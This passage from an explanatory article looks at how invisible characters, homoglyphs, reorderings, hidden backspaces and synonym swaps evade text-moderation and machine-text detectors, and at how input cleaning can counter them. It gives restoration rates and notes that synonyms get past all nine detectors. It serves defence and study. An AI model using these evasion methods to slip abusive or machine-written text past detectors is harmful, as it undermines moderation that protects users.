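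Internet domain names follow similar rules. A domain name containing an invisible character could pass for someone else's, but banning joiners would prevent some Persian and Indic names from being spelled correctly. *CONTEXTJ Rules*, a 2009 proposal, gives the needs of both as the reason for an exception. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012) quotes the resulting rule for the non-joiner from the standard RFC 5892. The rule allows the non-joiner only directly after a virama or between letters that would otherwise connect. The first exception is slightly looser than Unicode's rule A2, which also requires a letter after the non-joiner.

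These standards cover identifiers, such as domain names and account names, so a service that applies them to whole comments has to add its own rules. None of the three Unicode rules allows the joiners in a family emoji, so those would need a separate rule. The Unicode rules also don't cover the zero-width space, which a service might keep between two Thai or Khmer letters and delete between two Latin ones.

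The rules also leave some gaps. The Unicode Consortium notes that Tamil needs a joining character in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same as other sequences, and a writer could hide characters in them without a visible effect. For developers who know the script, the Consortium suggests tighter rules, such as refusing a joiner wherever common fonts would draw the text the same without it. This returns to the aim of treating texts alike when they look alike, but it requires separate work for each script. The approach is sensible, but neither of the two 2026 studies tried it, and how well it would work in a moderation service is unknown.

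### Changes that deletion cannot undo

To undo homoglyphs, a program needs a table matching each one to the letter it imitates. Shill and Nandi compared a small table they built themselves with Unicode's full published list. The two middle columns show the share of substituted letters that each table correctly restored in Dugan and colleagues' collection and in DetectRL.

| Table | Pairs | Restored, Dugan and colleagues | Restored, DetectRL | Unaltered texts changed, Dugan and colleagues |
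|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 47 | 99.3% | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| Full | 1,861 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 15.3% |

The full table repaired more letters but also changed more unattacked texts. It maps many different characters to the same letter, so a lookalike of capital "I" can come back as a lowercase "l". With the full table, four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more unaltered human texts than before, but none did with the small table. However, the small table did so well on the first collection because Shill and Nandi had built it around the letters this attack uses. On DetectRL it missed more than a third, and an attacker can choose letters that are not in the table.

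The small table mostly replaces Cyrillic and Greek letters with Latin ones. Applied to a Russian comment, it would turn ordinary words into a mixture of two alphabets. To avoid this, a service would have to use the table only on words that already mix alphabets or on text it classifies as English.

Reorderings and hidden backspaces require a different kind of repair. For reorderings, *Bad Characters* recommends storing the letters in the order the screen would show them. A program can likewise carry out each backspace before the text reaches the model.

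None of these defences works against synonyms. When an attacker replaces "big" with "large", both words are normal, so nothing in the text shows which was the original. Shill and Nandi's cleaning restored none of the texts altered this way. Synonyms also reduced detection by all nine detectors, so someone disguising machine-written text can switch to them with little loss if a service starts deleting zero-width characters. Synonyms are less useful to an abusive commenter, because a milder word may not convey the insult.

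### Who should clean the text?

Pajola and Conti compare hidden characters to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers learned to check user input before it reaches the database, and Pajola and Conti want every language service to do the same during preprocessing. That would make the vendor responsible for the check. *Bad Characters* addresses its recommendation to every firm that builds or deploys such a system, including the vendor's customers.

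The vendor is better placed to defend English text. It knows what its tokenizer does with each character, and one change protects all its customers, including those unaware of the problem. But the vendor sees only the text it receives. The people who run a forum for Persian speakers know which language its members write, which characters its pages display and whether they need to keep the original text as evidence. They can also act without waiting for the vendor.

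The vendor and the customer can both clean the text without interfering with each other. Mady and colleagues designed their cleaning so that a second pass changes nothing, and it adds almost no computing time. The risk is that each side assumes the other is doing it. A customer can check whether the vendor cleans text by sending the service a few sentences with and without hidden characters and comparing the scores. The customer should repeat the check from time to time, since the vendor may change its software without notice.

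Shill and Nandi ask researchers to say whether they cleaned the texts in their tests, because otherwise the results measure the cleaning more than the detector. Customers could likewise ask vendors whether they clean the texts they analyse. A forum with Persian or Sinhala users would also need to know which invisible characters the service removes, in which scripts, and whether it deletes them or replaces them with a space.
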